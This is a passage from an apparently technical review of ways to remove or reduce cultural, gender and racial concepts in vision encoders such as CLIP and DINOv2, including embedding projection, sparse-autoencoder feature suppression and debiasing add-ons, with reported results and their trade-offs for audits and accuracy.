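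The last two columns suggest that the control may not last. After some further training, an encoder that had learned from no pictures of people detected them as well as the others did. The same would presumably happen with dress or skin colour.

Nobody measured whether PASS reduced bias, and Asano and colleagues warn against treating it as free of bias. The pictures with known locations come mostly from the United States, Europe and Japan, and those from poorer countries may show them as tourists see them. PASS also still contains temples, street signs and meals, from which an encoder can learn about countries and religions. Excluding pictures of people might prevent an encoder from learning that certain faces go with certain scenes, but it wouldn't guarantee a neutral result on an association test, since Sirotkin and colleagues found apparent biases even in an untrained network.

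### Editing a concept out of the embeddings

Captions also provide a way to remove a concept after training. Because CLIP-type models put pictures and text in the same space, a developer can describe the unwanted concept in words, find its direction, and remove that direction from the pictures. Shrivastava and colleagues tried this for gender. They embedded pairs of sentences such as "I am a boy" and "I am a girl" and used principal component analysis to find the directions $v_1, \dots, v_k$ in which the pairs differ. They then subtracted those directions from each picture's embedding $h$:

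$$h' = h - \sum_{j=1}^{k} (h \cdot v_j)\,v_j$$

Before the edit, sentences about men had an average similarity of 0.085 to the closest pictures of men and 0.057 to the closest pictures of women. After the edit, the averages were 0.069 and 0.067, so the difference had almost disappeared.

But this test could hardly have failed. The test sentences came from the same set the team had used to find the gender directions. Once the edit removes those directions from the image embeddings, the part of a sentence's embedding that lies along them no longer affects its similarity to any picture. A linear probe trained on the edited embeddings might still detect gender from other clues, such as clothing or hair, but the team didn't try one. They also didn't measure whether the edit made the encoder worse at anything else.

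Nationality would be much harder to remove. Telling 211 countries apart could require up to 210 directions, a large part of an embedding with several hundred numbers, and many of those directions would also carry information about food, buildings and landscape. The edit may also not affect a multimodal language model, because the Tiny-LLaVA method takes image features from a layer before the shared space. DINOv2 has no shared space with text, so a developer who trains without captions cannot make this edit.

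### Suppressing a single feature

Sparse autoencoders allow more precise edits and also work on encoders trained without text. Stevens and colleagues suppressed the "sand" feature in DINOv2 with small side effects, but they don't report averages for the intended effect or the side effects.

Suppressing a feature may still fail to hide nationality, because it subtracts only $f_k(x)\,d_k$ from the activations $x$, where $f_k(x)$ is the feature's value and $d_k$ is its direction. If CLIP's Brazil feature is inactive for a photo of a side street in Recife, $f_k(x)$ is zero and suppression changes nothing, although a probe may still classify the street as Brazilian. If the feature is active, suppression lowers the score of a probe $w \cdot x + b$ by only $f_k(x)\,(w \cdot d_k)$, and the other clues to nationality remain. Suppression is therefore better suited to stopping one specific unwanted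 response than to removing a whole concept.

### Debiasing the embeddings

Debiasing methods try to remove an association while keeping most other information. For CLIP, Zhang and colleagues trained a small add-on network that estimates the part of each embedding related to race, gender or age, and subtracts it. They did this for pictures and text together because the two encoders have different biases. They also trained the network so that two sentences that differ only in the group they mention behave alike after their embeddings are edited, and used the original CLIP's matches between pictures and text as a target.

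They measured bias with a score called MaxSkew. For a description that mentions no group, it finds the group most over-represented among the retrieved faces and takes the logarithm of how many times its fair share that group receives. These are the results for race, where the add-on learned from FairFace and never from UTKFace, a different collection of faces:

| Measure | Original CLIP | Debiased CLIP |
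|---|---|---|
| Racial skew on FairFace | 0.528 | 0.353 |
| Racial skew on UTKFace | 0.575 | 0.378 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 68.31% | 68.07% |
| Finding the picture for a caption | 85.5% | 83.8% |

On FairFace, the most over-represented group typically went from 1.70 times its fair share to 1.42 times. This is a clear improvement with small drawbacks, but more than half of the excess remains. Older methods had larger drawbacks. One reduced gender bias but lowered a smaller CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy by 3.8 points, and another increased age bias in the model it was supposed to correct.

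The improvement may also depend on the kind of picture. When the add-on was trained to reduce gender bias on faces, the skew on FairFace fell from 0.218 to 0.080, but on a set of full-body photographs it fell only from 0.478 to 0.446. That set has no race labels, so nobody knows whether the racial improvement would shrink too. Zhang and colleagues also needed race labels for training, and they didn't test nationality or religion.

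Even so, debiasing is the only one of these methods with a measured reduction in racial bias and a measured drawback. A developer who wants to stop a photo search from returning mostly one group has more reason to start with debiasing than with removing captions.

### What a developer would lose

If one of these methods did remove cultural concepts completely, the encoder would do worse at some tasks that people reasonably want it to do. Zhao and colleagues give the example of tilgul, an Indian sweet made from sesame seeds and jaggery. Qwen correctly linked a picture of it to the festival of Makar Sankrant, but chose a different festival after the researchers switched off its neurons for India. An encoder that treated tilgul like any other sweet would cause the same mistake at an earlier stage, and the language model could do little to correct it.

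Similar mistakes could affect dress and ritual. A tool that describes pictures to blind people should be able to tell a wedding from a funeral as reliably in Ghana as in England. People whose customs are rare in the training data already get worse results, and removing the relevant concepts would probably hurt them most.

The loss would also affect audits, because researchers use encoders as measuring instruments. If Holtermann and colleagues had used an encoder that gave pictures of German and Finnish people the same embedding, their two averages, $g$ and $l$, would have been nearly identical and the scores close to zero. Generators that put snow and saunas in every image for a Finnish prompt would then have looked balanced.

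Audits that use human labels would still work on an encoder without cultural concepts. A researcher could compare its error rates between countries on Dollar Street, or between groups in FairFace, even if it couldn't recognise those countries or groups. But people can't label the roughly 200 million human figures that Girrbach and colleagues examined in LAION-400M, so audits of whole training sets need an encoder that can tell groups apart. A developer who removes cultural concepts from a product should therefore keep a second encoder that still has them and use it for audits.
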